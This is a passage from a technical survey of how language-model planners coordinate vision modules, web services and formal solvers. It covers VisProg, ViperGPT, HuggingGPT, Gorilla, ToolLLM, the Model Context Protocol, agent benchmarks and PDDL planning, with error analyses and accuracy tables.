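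Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, repeated the error analysis with 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets: GQA, NLVRv2 and a set of questions about photographs from the Open Images collection. They found that vision models caused most of the errors and that very few programs were wrong. The results differ partly because their planner was DeepSeek-V3, which is much newer than GPT-3. They also put all vision errors in one category, whereas Gupta and Kembhavi counted them by module. VisProg got about half of its GQA test questions right. If the runs Gupta and Kembhavi inspected were typical, wrong programs caused only about a third of its failures even in 2022.

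Wan and colleagues then trained the vision models and left the planner unchanged. In the inspected samples of 100 examples per dataset, accuracy rose by 6 points on GQA, 7 on NLVRv2 and 26 on Open Images. The GQA gain is only six questions, but accuracy also rose on the full test sets. When BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, answered the questions, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA, from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVRv2, and from 44.9% to 64.9% on Open Images.

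Errors also shift from planner to perception within a single study when the planner improves. *SCOPE* (Hindsbo, Ehsani and Mishra, 2026) describes a system that controls a camera that can turn, tilt and zoom. A user might ask it to turn right in 15-degree steps until at least six traffic cones are in view. The planner is a small open language model that receives no images. It sends commands to the camera and questions to a vision-language model, which answers in text. VisProg's planner writes the whole program in advance, but this one chooses each step after receiving the previous result.

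Hindsbo and colleagues tested 19 pairs of planner and vision-language model on 536 tasks in simulated street scenes. Another language model read the record of each run and assigned one cause to each failure. Weak planners often claimed things that no tool had reported, or wrote imprecise arguments such as "car" for "car to the right". Stronger planners seldom made these mistakes, so most of their remaining failures were miscounts and misread signs. If every perception failure had been a success, average accuracy would have risen from 66.2% to 82.0%. Perception therefore caused just under half of all errors across the 19 pairs, and a larger share of the strongest planners' errors.

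The choice of planner still mattered more overall. With the same family of vision-language models, switching planners changed accuracy by 5.6 to 12.4 points, while switching vision-language models changed it by at most 6.9. With the vision-language model Moondream3, a planner with 4 billion parameters solved 61.4% of tasks, one with 30 billion solved 73.8%, and one with 80 billion solved 69.3%. Hindsbo and colleagues read many of the judging model's explanations and mostly agreed with them, but ran no formal comparison with human graders. Each failure also received only one label, so the labels don't show when two parts failed together.

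### What the failures look like

*Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* (Khan, BG and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looked for a squirrel in a photograph and relied on the detector to return an empty list if there was none. The photograph showed a dog, which the detector labeled as a squirrel. The program was correct and ran without crashing, but its later lines used the detected box as if it contained a squirrel.

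In another example, the system had to find "the longer row of meatballs". A detector can draw a box around each meatball, but no module returns rows. The program would have to reconstruct the rows from the box positions and compare their lengths. Such a program is hard for a planner to write without seeing how the meatballs lie on the plate.

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) tested ViperGPT on adding two handwritten numbers shown in an image. With CodeLlama-13B as planner, the program was logically wrong and accuracy was almost 0%. GPT-4o wrote a correct program, but the system still got only 19.7% of sums right with three-digit numbers, because the detector couldn't pick out the individual digits. In these tests the planner wrote one program per task and the system ran it on every image, so a planning mistake affected every image, while detector mistakes varied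 from image to image.

Stanic and colleagues found planning mistakes that were easier to overlook. Asked for the second person from the right, the planner correctly sorted the people from left to right but then took the second in the list instead of the second from the end. Such a program runs without raising an error and returns a box around the wrong person.

Some failures can't be clearly attributed to either the planner or the vision module. Khan and colleagues point out that a detector may find a "white mug" easily but struggle with a "microwaveable mug". One of their programs passed "meat in a box" to the detector in a single call, which was too complicated for it. The failure could be attributed to the detector for missing the object or to the planner for writing that query. It is best described as an interface error, because the argument lies outside what the module can handle. Wan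 and colleagues sorted failures into wrong programs, wrong vision outputs and other causes, with no separate category for interface errors, so the planner may have caused some of the failures they counted as vision errors.

### Repairs

The planner can call for operations its modules cannot perform, and one fix is to train it on what they can do. Khan and colleagues had CodeLlama-7B write programs for about 10,000 GQA questions, ran them, trained the model on those that gave the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Accuracy on GQA rose from 50.0% to 59.2%, compared with 53.9% for the larger GPT-3.5-turbo without this training. The vision models stayed the same, so all of the gain came from better programs. This 9.2-point gain is larger than the 3.7 points that Wan and colleagues gained on GQA by improving the vision models under a strong planner, which fits the pattern in SCOPE.

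With this method, the model can learn from flawed programs, because they sometimes give the right answer, especially when the only possible answers are yes and no. Accuracy fell in later rounds until Khan and colleagues added a few programs that people had corrected by hand.

Another repair is to check the program's answer. In *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes tests before it writes the program. For the question "What appliance is above the bananas?", the tests require the answer to be text, one or two words long, and the name of an appliance. The planner's prompt for the program includes the tests, and the system also runs them on the program's answer. If the program crashes or its answer fails a test, a vision-language model answers the original question instead. The results below are for GQA, with Llama3-8B as the planner and BLIP-2 as the fallback.

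| System | Right answers on GQA |
|---|---|
| BLIP-2 answers every question, no program | 42.4% |
| Program, no fallback | 39.1% |
| Program, with BLIP-2 if it crashes | 40.1% |
| Program written with the tests in view, no fallback | 43.8% |
| The same, with BLIP-2 if it crashes | 45.8% |
| The same, with BLIP-2 also if the answer fails a test | 46.1% |

The ordinary programs did worse than BLIP-2 alone, even with BLIP-2 as a fallback. Showing the planner the tests added 4.7 points, and using the fallback after crashes added another 2.0. Running the tests on the answers added only 0.3, although it tripled how often the system gave up on its program, from 3.3% to 10.0% of questions. The tests mostly check what kind of answer the program returned. If the right answer is "yes", a test that accepts either "yes" or "no" will pass the wrong one. These tests catch a small fraction of the errors,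 and about 8% of the more elaborate tests raised false alarms by rejecting the correct answer.

Stanic and colleagues tried several repairs on their own version of ViperGPT, with different planners and vision models. To stop the planner from confusing left with right or before with after, they gave it ready-made functions for such relations. This raised the score on RefCOCO from 38.4% to 42.3%, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the order of events in videos from 11.5% to 57.6%. When a program crashed, it helped to ask the planner again from scratch, but not to show it the code and the error message.

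They also adjusted the detector, which reports an object only if its confidence passes a cut-off. If the detector found nothing and the program failed, the system lowered the cut-off and ran the program again, which added 3.0 points on RefCOCO and 1.0 on GQA. But a lower cut-off also produces more false detections, such as the squirrel.

Wan and colleagues' repair uses the probabilities that vision models produce and VisProg discards. An object detector usually proposes several regions, each with a probability, and the question-answering model gives a probability to every possible answer, but VisProg keeps only the most likely region or answer. This makes the vision models hard to train from final answers alone. Training requires measuring whether a slight change inside a model makes the right answer more or less likely, but such a change usually leaves the model's top choice, and so the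 program's output, unchanged.

Wan and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of each intermediate answer over all the regions k that the detector proposes:

P(answer) = Σₖ P(answer | region k) × P(region k).

They then combine the intermediate answers by the rules of probability. In one GQA example, the question is whether there is a laptop or a chair made of plastic. If p is the probability that the laptop is plastic and q the probability that the chair is, then the probability of "yes" is

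1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

For the laptop, the question-answering model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" a probability p of 0.30. VisProg stored a plain "no", and the final answer was wrong. If q is 0.10 (a made-up figure), the formula gives "yes" a probability of 1 − 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.37, which rises smoothly with p. Training on the correct final answer therefore raises p, even though the laptop has no label. After training, p was 0.99 and the system answered correctly.

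The system uses the probabilities only during training, and runs the program in the usual way when it answers a question. Training still helped when some of the programs were bad. When Wan and colleagues deliberately corrupted 20% of the programs in the training data, the gain on GQA fell from 3.7 points to 3.6. When they corrupted half, it fell to 2.6.

### Asking the vision model directly

The planner in these systems never sees the image, so it cannot attempt the questions alone. One can measure what the program adds by comparing its accuracy with that of the vision-language model that answers its smaller questions, when that model is given the whole question directly. Five studies allow this comparison on GQA.

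| Study | Vision model | Whole question to the vision model | Program that calls it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022 | ViLT | 47.8% | 50.5% | +2.7 |
| Surís and colleagues, 2023 | BLIP-2 | 44.7% | 48.1% | +3.4 |
| Stanic and colleagues, 2024 | PaLI-3 | 40.1% | 33.4% | −6.7 |
| Koo and colleagues, 2024 | BLIP-2 | 42.4% | 46.1% | +3.7 |
| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | InternVL1.5-2B | 63.2% | 56.3% | −6.9 |

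Only differences within a row are meaningful, because the studies used different samples and settings. Each difference is a gain minus a harm, and no study reports the two separately. The last row fits the balance of gain and harm expected for a stronger model. The row for Stanic and colleagues does not, since PaLI-3 was weak on its own and the programs still did worse. This may be because their planner worked without the hand-written examples that VisProg and ViperGPT relied on.

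Wan and colleagues replaced the detector and the question-answering model with newer ones, but this did not close the gap. The program's accuracy before their special training stayed at 56.2%. Training on GQA raised the accuracy of both versions of the InternVL1.5 system, to 64.6% for the model alone and 58.0% for the program. On Open Images, which neither version had trained on, the program did better, with 44.7% against 42.7% for the model alone. Wan and colleagues attribute this to small questions that recur from one dataset to another. A model that has learned to answer "What is the person wearing?" about a cropped figure can reuse that skill even if the full questions and photographs look different.

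Chen and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by changing the images while keeping the rule the same. Besides the handwritten sums, they used two other tasks. In one, the system must say whether a row of handwritten zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. In the other, it must say whether all shapes of the same kind have the same colour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on the smallest images, which contained three-digit numbers, three digits or three shapes. They then tested it on sizes five and seven.

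They compared this model with ViperGPT and with a third method, in which the vision-language model only lists what is in the image and a fixed logical program applies the rule, which a person supplies.

| Task | Method | Size 3 | Size 5 | Size 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | Fine-tuned end-to-end | 79.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| | ViperGPT | 19.7% | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| | Model lists, fixed rule decides | 54.6% | 57.8% | 52.1% |
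| Odd number of ones | Fine-tuned end-to-end | 99.8% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| | ViperGPT | 85.7% | 45.4% | 42.7% |
| | Model lists, fixed rule decides | 97.4% | 72.8% | 60.3% |
| Same shape, same colour | Fine-tuned end-to-end | 100.0% | 64.3% | 57.8% |
| | ViperGPT | 96.6% | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| | Model lists, fixed rule decides | 96.0% | 90.0% | 92.2% |

The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on rows of three zeros and ones but no better than chance on rows of five, so it had learned something about rows of three rather than the rule. Larger versions of the model without fine-tuning also stayed at around 50% on rows of five. ViperGPT had a correct program for every task but stayed accurate only on the shapes, where its detector worked well. The fixed rule was the most stable method, and its remaining errors came from recognition. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model only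 to list the digits, again on rows of three, accuracy on rows of seven rose from 60.3% to 83.8%.

Fine-tuning does not always fail this way. A different model, InternVL3.5-8B, kept 97.7% on seven shapes after fine-tuning, but fell to 13.5% on seven-digit sums. With that model, the fixed rule stayed above 78% on all nine tests. Both models are small by current standards, and newer vision-language models can crop and zoom into an image themselves, so the largest ones might do better.

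Someone has to write the fixed rule in logical form for each new task, a step ViperGPT avoids. Chen and colleagues got nearly identical results when they replaced their logical circuit with an ordinary code program for the same rule. Their advantage over ViperGPT therefore came from having a single vision-language model list the contents of the image, instead of using a chain that began with a separate detector. With InternVL3.5-8B answering its questions, ViperGPT got 50.4% right on three shapes and 94.3% on seven.

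## HuggingGPT, ToolLLM and the Model Context Protocol: choosing among many models and web services

VisProg and ViperGPT had so few modules that their prompts could describe every one. By 2023, developers had put hundreds of thousands of AI models and tens of thousands of web services online, far more than a prompt could describe. To use them, a planner has to find the right one, often among several that look alike, and then call it in the format its owner requires.

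### HuggingGPT's four stages

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) connected ChatGPT to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models with descriptions of what they do. ChatGPT could not process images or sound at the time, so it planned the work and left the rest to the published models. HuggingGPT handles a request in four stages.

1. Planning. The prompt lists 24 types of task, such as object detection, translation and text-to-speech, and includes some sample requests with their plans. ChatGPT writes a list of tasks for the new request. Each task has a number, its arguments, and the numbers of any tasks that must finish before it.
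2. Selection. For each task, ordinary code finds the models of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads and gives ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few. ChatGPT picks one and states a reason.
3. Execution. The system runs the chosen models, at the same time where no task depends on another.
4. Reply. ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the choices and the results, and writes the answer.

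In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the user supplies a picture of a printed line and asks the system to read it aloud.

| Stage | Task 0 | Task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Image-to-text, on the user's picture | Text-to-speech, on a placeholder that stands for the output of task 0 |
| Selection | TrOCR, a text reader from Microsoft | FastSpeech 2, a speech model from Facebook |
| Execution | Returns "INVOICE NO: 18301/102/T0305" | Receives that text in place of the placeholder and returns an audio file |
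| Reply | ChatGPT quotes the text | ChatGPT gives the location of the audio file |

ChatGPT writes the plan before the picture's contents are known, so it can't write the argument for task 1. The placeholder solves this. It also lets the invoice number go directly from one module to the next, so ChatGPT can't miscopy a digit on the way, although it could still do so in the written reply.

Selection is riskier here because the type "image-to-text" covers both models that read print and models that describe scenes. In another example, a task of the same type returned a caption about giraffes and zebras in a field. If ChatGPT had picked a captioning model for the invoice, the speech model might have read out "a piece of paper with writing on it", with no error message. Ranking by downloads adds another risk, because a specialised model with few downloads may never reach the shortlist.

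The last stage can also go wrong. A user submitted a picture of a tiger and asked what the animal was and what it was doing. An image classifier gave "tiger" a score of 89%. A question-answering model gave "sitting" 83% and "laying down" 74%, and a captioning model described a striped zebra lying on a rock. ChatGPT answered that the tiger was lying down. It sensibly left out the zebra, but it also left out the higher-scoring answer, "sitting", and reported 77.8% for "laying down", a figure that no module had returned.

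Three people judged how HuggingGPT handled 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as planner, they found that 78% of the plans and 84% of the model choices made sense for the request, and that 63% of the final answers met the request. Multiplying the first two figures gives 66%, close to the 63% success rate, so most failures may have begun before any module ran. Shen and colleagues also compared plans with human-written ones for 46 complex requests. GPT-4 matched 41% of the linear plans and 58% of the branching ones, but this comparison covered only the types of task, not their arguments.

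### Gorilla and ToolLLM: training on thousands of services

HuggingGPT relied on what ChatGPT could already do. Two other projects of 2023 trained open models specifically to write calls.

For *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected the documentation of 1,645 AI models from the public collections Hugging Face, TorchHub and TensorFlow Hub. A call here is a line of code that loads one of these models, with the model's name among the arguments. GPT-4 wrote ten user requests for each model without naming the model. Patil and colleagues then trained LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, on pairs of requests and correct calls, and named the result Gorilla.

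To recognise invented calls, the grading program extracts the function and its arguments from the generated code, then searches the collected documentation for an entry with the same function and required arguments. The call is correct if it matches the right entry, an ordinary error if it matches a different one, and invented if it matches none. GPT-4, for example, sometimes named models that did not exist.

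Given only the user's request, GPT-4 invented 37% of its calls on TorchHub, 37% on Hugging Face and 79% on TensorFlow Hub. Gorilla invented 7%, 11% and 5%. GPT-4 had to recall the names from memory, whereas Gorilla had trained on the catalogue. Patil and colleagues therefore also gave the planner one page of documentation with each request. These are GPT-4's results on TorchHub:

| Page in GPT-4's input | Right call | Existing but wrong call | Invented call |
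|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 24.7% | 36.6% |
| Best match from a keyword search | 35.5% | 53.2% | 11.3% |
| Best match from a search with an OpenAI model | 59.1% | 39.8% | 1.1% |
| The correct page | 66.1% | 33.3% | 0.5% |

Keyword search removed most of the invented calls but left slightly fewer correct ones, because wrong calls to existing models more than doubled. Judged only by the rate of invented calls, the system would seem much improved. Keyword search may even have made it worse, since an invented call normally stops with an error message, while a call to the wrong model can produce a wrong result without warning.

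In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) used live web services from RapidAPI, a marketplace for application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. ChatGPT wrote requests that needed one or several of these services, then searched for a series of calls that would answer each request, making every call to the real service. Qin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 on the 126,486 successful examples.

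One wrong call could trap ChatGPT in a loop, so ToolLLM let it abandon an approach, return to an earlier step and try another. ChatGPT completed 35% of requests with a single attempt, 64% with backtracking, and 45% with repeated fresh attempts at the same total cost as backtracking. The chain formula p^N assumes that a system never recovers from an error, so it does not apply here.

In the main test, with backtracking, the trained model completed 66.7% of requests, ChatGPT 64.8% and GPT-4 71.1%. A ChatGPT-based grader judged completion and agreed with people 87% of the time. The trained model could also use catalogues it had not been trained on. On Patil and colleagues' test, it invented between 6% and 16% of its calls, depending on the collection. Neither project ran its models on the same requests without any services, so their results don't measure how much the services helped or harmed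 performance.

### The Model Context Protocol

Each of these projects described services in its own way. Commercial developers also lacked a shared standard, so a company that wanted its calendar to work with three AI assistants had to write three connectors. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025.

Under MCP, the owner of a service runs a small program called an MCP server. An assistant's application connects to the server and requests its list of tools. The server returns a schema for each tool, and the application places these schemas in the planner's input. When the planner writes a call, the application forwards it to the server, which runs it and sends back the result. With 10 assistants and 100 services, developers write 110 programs instead of up to 1,000 connectors.

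Because the list arrives when the application connects, a planner can use a service that did not exist during its training. The application can also reject calls to tools that aren't on the list, including any the planner invented. This check doesn't catch the kind of invention that Patil and colleagues saw most, in which the planner calls a real function with a made-up model or repository name. A schema that requires only text will accept the made-up name.

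The Model Context Protocol also does not make choosing a tool easier. It does not ensure that tool descriptions are accurate or prevent two servers from offering near-identical tools. Because it makes services easy to connect, the planner has to choose from a longer list.

### How the choice goes wrong

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (APB; Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the planner on its own. APB has 4,209 cases from 22 fields. In most of them, a language model decides whether the plan would work by comparing it with a reference, without running it. Some cases require the complete plan in advance, as in HuggingGPT, while others provide what has happened so far and require only the next one to three steps. Sun and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025.

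To test selection, they added between two and ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones.

| Model | Complete plan, original tools | Complete plan, extra tools | Next steps, original tools | Next steps, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 55.4% | 85.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 67.0% | 86.7% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2% | 69.9% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 21.4% | 73.3% | 69.6% |
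| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.7% | 29.7% | 74.0% | 75.5% |

The extra tools lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points for complete plans and less than 1 point for next steps across all twelve models. A planner that writes everything in advance chooses from the longer list at every step, so its errors compound, while one that works step by step makes fewer choices at a time and can see earlier results. The weaker models lost little on complete plans because most of their plans were already wrong without the extra tools.

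At most ten extra tools is far fewer than RapidAPI's thousands, so the tools' similarity seems to matter as well as their number. Another test by Sun and colleagues also suggests this. They took 106 tasks that five leading models had all planned correctly, added alternative tools with different prices, and asked the models for the cheapest plan that worked. Between 9% and 18% of the new plans were wrong.

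Planners can get a tool's arguments wrong when the request omits necessary information. Sun and colleagues removed such information from 100 tasks, so the right response was to say that the task could not be done as stated. GPT-5 did so in 40 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the twelve models, in 65. In the rest, the models usually filled the gap with an assumption. They noticed contradictory instructions more easily, and GPT-5 refused 80 of those 100 tasks. Planners also misunderstand what a tool does or how to use it. GPT-5 made at least one such mistake in 8% of its next-step answers, and InternVL3.5-30B, the weakest model, in 27%.

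A planner may invent a service when the one it needs is missing. When Sun and colleagues removed a necessary tool from 100 tasks, GPT-5 refused 75, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16, and Qwen3-VL-30B refused 2. A planner that does not refuse may invent a call or use an unsuitable tool, but either way its plan cannot work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced such plans for 84 of the 100 tasks, although it was one of the best planners when all the tools were present.

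Services also change and break, and their documentation goes out of date. Qin and colleagues collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI and kept 16,464, fewer than a third, after filtering out those that returned errors or were badly maintained. Patil and colleagues showed that Gorilla, when trained with documentation pages in its input, could follow later edits to those pages without retraining. When a page replaced one version of a model with another, Gorilla's call changed to match. They gave examples of this but no success rate.

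APB includes 300 cases in which a crucial tool returns a faulty result and a substitute is available. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute 78% of the time and GPT-5 76%. GPT-4o switched only 42% of the time, and in 46% of cases it used a different tool in some other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the same broken tool again in 24% of cases. A retry would be reasonable after a brief network fault, but Sun and colleagues count only the switch as the best response. A silent error gives the planner no sign that it should switch.

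Long descriptions cost money and take up space in the planner's input even when it chooses well. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate websites, and one of its collections averaged 437 APIs per site. If each description took 100 tokens (a made-up figure), an application that gave the planner all 437 would use 43,700 tokens on descriptions alone. It would send them again with every step, so a ten-step task would use 437,000. Providers often charge less for repeated input, but it still takes up room that the planner needs for results.

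### Searching the catalogue first, and calling services from code

One remedy is to add a search step before the planner, so that the planner sees only a few descriptions. HuggingGPT did this crudely by filtering models by task type and downloads. Qin and colleagues trained a small neural network to compare the user's request with each API's documentation and pass on the five best matches out of more than 16,000. With these five, their model completed 67.3% of requests, compared with 66.7% when they gave it the APIs that each request had been written for. The search sometimes found a better service than the intended one.

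The search step can miss the right service, though, and then the planner cannot choose it. Suppose a planner chooses correctly 80% of the time from the full list and 95% of the time from a shortlist that contains the right service. If the search includes the right service 90% of the time, overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, which beats the full list. If the search includes it only 70% of the time, accuracy falls to about 67%. The shortlist improves accuracy only if the search includes the right service more than 0.80 / 0.95, or about 84%, of the time.

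Gorilla's accuracy fell sharply when a search gave it the wrong documentation page. The version trained without documentation pages got 72% of its Hugging Face calls right from memory, but only 11% when Patil and colleagues added the top result of a keyword search to its input. Training with the correct page in the input raised accuracy to 91% when the page was right at test time, but only to 17% with the keyword search. Much of the difference in outcome between Gorilla and ToolLLM comes from the search. Qin and colleagues trained ToolLLM's search on examples from the catalogue and gave the model five results, while Patil and colleagues used general-purpose searches and gave Gorilla one.

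Another remedy is to let the planner write a program that calls the services, as ViperGPT did with vision models. Suppose a user wants the cheapest of 40 hotels. If the planner calls a price service 40 times, all 40 results go into its input, and it has to compare them by reading. If it writes a loop instead, the program stores the results in variables and returns one line. The planner never has to copy a price, which removes a source of interface errors. The planner can also look up a service's description only when the program needs it, which keeps the long list out of the prompt.

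The drawback is that the planner writes the loop before it has any results. If the hotel service gives some prices per night and others for the whole stay, a planner reading the results might notice, but the loop will compare them anyway and return the wrong hotel in the expected format. It therefore helps to make one call and check the result before writing the loop.

Sun and colleagues instead had Gemini 3 Pro criticise a plan before the planner carried it out. The planner revised the plan once, then executed it in one of two simulated environments, each with 200 tasks. In one environment, ToolSandbox, the share of GPT-4o's plans that were correct rose from 61.5% to 84.5%, but its execution score rose only from 79.2 to 83.3 out of 100. Revising the plan improved execution in all six combinations of planner and environment, but by much less than the gains in plan correctness would suggest.

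### Services compared with an ordinary browser

Many websites have no public API, or only a limited one, but an agent can still use them as a person does, by clicking, typing and reading the page. One API call can replace a long series of clicks, each of which might fail, so tools ought to help. Lou and colleagues tested this with five models on 764 tasks from WebArena, which uses working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. Each task was confined to one site.

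The comparison covered three existing systems. Hybrid-Agent gives the model APIs that people wrote for the sites. WALT and SkillWeaver give it tools that a language model wrote by exploring the sites and saving useful sequences of actions as functions.

| Model | Hybrid-Agent, browser only | Hybrid-Agent, with human-written APIs | WALT, browser only | WALT, with tools written by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
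| GPT-5 | 36.5% | 49.9% | 52.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% | 38.9% | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2% | 42.7% | 44.5% | 46.6% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% | 31.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 28.6% |

Human-written APIs raised every model's score by 12 to 20 points. Tools written by GPT-5-mini helped the three weaker models, made no difference to GPT-5-mini itself, and slightly hurt GPT-5. Only GPT-5-nano gained consistently from SkillWeaver's tools, which GPT-4o had written. Lou and colleagues conclude that a model can pass some of its ability to a weaker one by writing tools for it, but that stronger models gain little from those tools.

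They tested this by varying which model wrote the tools. On WALT's forum tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 47.4% of the time without tools, 37.7% with tools written by GPT-4o, 39.5% with tools written by GPT-5-mini, and 48.2% with its own. GPT-5-nano, which succeeded 17.5% of the time without tools, improved with all three sets. With only 106 tasks, differences of a point or two are not meaningful, but the strongest model's loss of nearly ten points is harder to dismiss.

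In the table, all five models did better with WALT's browser and no tools than with Hybrid-Agent's browser and hundreds of human-written APIs, which weakens the case for APIs. The two systems give the model different views of a page, and WALT includes a screenshot. So the large gains in Hybrid-Agent come partly from starting with a weak browser, and a developer might gain as much by improving how the model sees the page.

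What the tools do also matters. SkillWeaver saved long, specialised sequences of actions as tools, such as searching a shop and marking the results as on sale. These tools contained loops and conditions that depended on the state of the page, and the agents never called a large share of them during the tests. Lou and colleagues recommend using tools for short operations that always work the same way, such as a search, and leaving decisions that depend on the page to the model.

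### Tasks that combine photographs, search and code

The hardest tests of choosing among modules start from a photograph and need several kinds of tool. *OWLViz* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contains 248 questions about pictures, some of them dark or blurred. A question might ask how many umbrellas have three or more colours, or on which road in Fairfax, Virginia, a photograph was taken. People answered 69.2% correctly, taking less than a minute per question. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools, scored 27.1% when a judging model compared answers by meaning and 21.5% when answers had to match exactly.

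Systems with tools scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of them used GPT-4o as their planner, so it is fairer to compare them with GPT-4o alone.

| System | Exact match | Match by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Hugging Face's agent, with vision tools and web browsing | 18.3% | 24.1% |
| DynaSaur, which writes its own functions as it goes | 16.2% | 26.7% |
| ViperGPT, with GPT-4o as planner | 7.6% | 12.4% |
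| LLaVA-Plus, with a fixed set of vision tools | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Results depend more on the system than on whether it has tools. Two systems scored 5 and 7 points higher than GPT-4o when graded by meaning, while ViperGPT and LLaVA-Plus did much worse than the model that planned for them. Nguyen and colleagues also tested two agents that operate a computer screen with a mouse, which averaged fewer than one click per question. None of their answers was an exact match.

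Nguyen and colleagues noticed that DynaSaur often wrote its reasoning as comments in the code and answered without running any tool, so they told it to check each answer with at least one. On a sample of 100 questions, its calls to a text reader rose from 34 to 262, but it got only two more questions right. In one example, DynaSaur had to name the shop opposite a plot of land for sale. It read the sign, searched the web and found the plot's address in Eugene, Oregon, but then wrongly answered "Starbucks Coffee". It had chosen suitable tools and used them competently up to the last step, which required knowing what stood across the street.

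*AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 209 longer tasks built from real photographs and screenshots. In one, the user wants to lay a floor like the one in a picture. The agent has to match the style, find the product online, read how much a pack covers and work out the cost for a room. Every agent had web search, image search, a page reader and a code interpreter, and could take up to 30 turns.

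Gemini 3 Pro did best, getting 57 of 209 tasks right (27.3%), while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each got 24.4%. These scores date from March 2026, and OWLViz tested even older models, so neither set of scores is a good guide to how well the models of late 2026 perform. Comparisons within one model stay valid for longer.

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 13.4% |
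| Image processing only | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| Search and page reading only | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| All | 27.3% | 17.7% |

Nearly all the benefit came from search for Gemini 3 Pro, whereas for Claude Sonnet 4.5 search alone added nothing and the benefit came from cropping and enlarging the image. Su and colleagues suggest that Gemini reads small details well enough to search for the right thing. An agent that misidentifies the floor will search for the wrong product and get the wrong price, however good the search engine is. Misidentifying something in the picture was the most common error in all four models whose failures the study examined.

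With tools, Gemini 3 Pro solved a net 19 more tasks, but Su and colleagues do not report how many tasks it solved only without tools. Their selection also favours tools, because they removed every task that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools, and this excluded many of the tasks on which tools could do harm.

Gemini 3 Flash also made 16 attempts at each task. At least one attempt was right on 51.7% of tasks, compared with 21.1% for a single attempt. When the model had to pick the best of its 16 attempts, it was right on 30.6%. On about a fifth of the tasks, then, it had found the right answer with its tools but picked a wrong one.

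## Planning programs and proof engines: translating a problem into a formal language

Unlike photograph tasks where an agent must pick the best of several answers, some problems have an exact test for their answers. A program can check every move of a plan for stacking boxes, or every line of a proof, and it can often find the plan or proof too. But these programs read only formal languages, in which every symbol has one fixed meaning, and few people can write in these languages. So the language model translates the problem into a formal statement, a solver searches for the answer, and the model puts the answer back into ordinary words.

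Two 2023 systems established this approach. LLM+P had a language model turn the description of a planning task into PDDL, ran a classical planner on it, and translated the plan back into natural language. Logic-LM did much the same for logic puzzles, and returned the solver's error messages to the model so that it could correct its translation.

Jurassic-X divided the work in the same way when it copied two numbers out of a sentence for a calculator. Here the model passes a whole problem to the solver, sometimes with hundreds of facts, so there are far more places for an interface error. In return, the solver offers strong guarantees about the problem as written. Fast Downward, a free planning program that several of the systems below use, returns only plans that obey the stated rules, and with suitable settings it returns an optimal one. Given enough time, a planning program can also prove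 that no plan exists.

### One missing fact in a block-stacking problem

A planning task in PDDL is written as two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block only if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it and the arm is empty. The problem file lists the objects, the facts at the start and the goal. Usually the domain file already exists, and the language model writes only a problem file for each request.

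Suppose a user says, "The blue block is on the red one, and the green block is next to them. Build a tower with green at the bottom, red in the middle and blue on top." A correct problem file looks like this.

```
(define (problem tower)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects red blue green)
  (:init (on-table red) (on blue red) (clear blue)
         (on-table green) (clear green)
         (arm-empty))
  (:goal (and (on red green) (on blue red))))
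```

"Clear" means nothing is on top of the block. A planning program finds six actions: lift blue off red, put it on the table, pick up red, stack it on green, pick up blue, and stack it on red. Small changes to the file have very different effects.

| Change to the file | What the planning program returns |
|---|---|
| Misspell "on-table" as "on-tabel" | An error message, with no search |
| Leave (clear green) out of the start | No plan |
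| Leave (on blue red) out of the goal | A four-action plan that ends with the blue block on the table |
| State that all three blocks are on the table and clear | A four-action plan that begins by picking up the red block, although the blue one is on top of it |

The misspelling is a syntax error. The domain file declares which words the problem file may use, so the program can identify the undeclared word.

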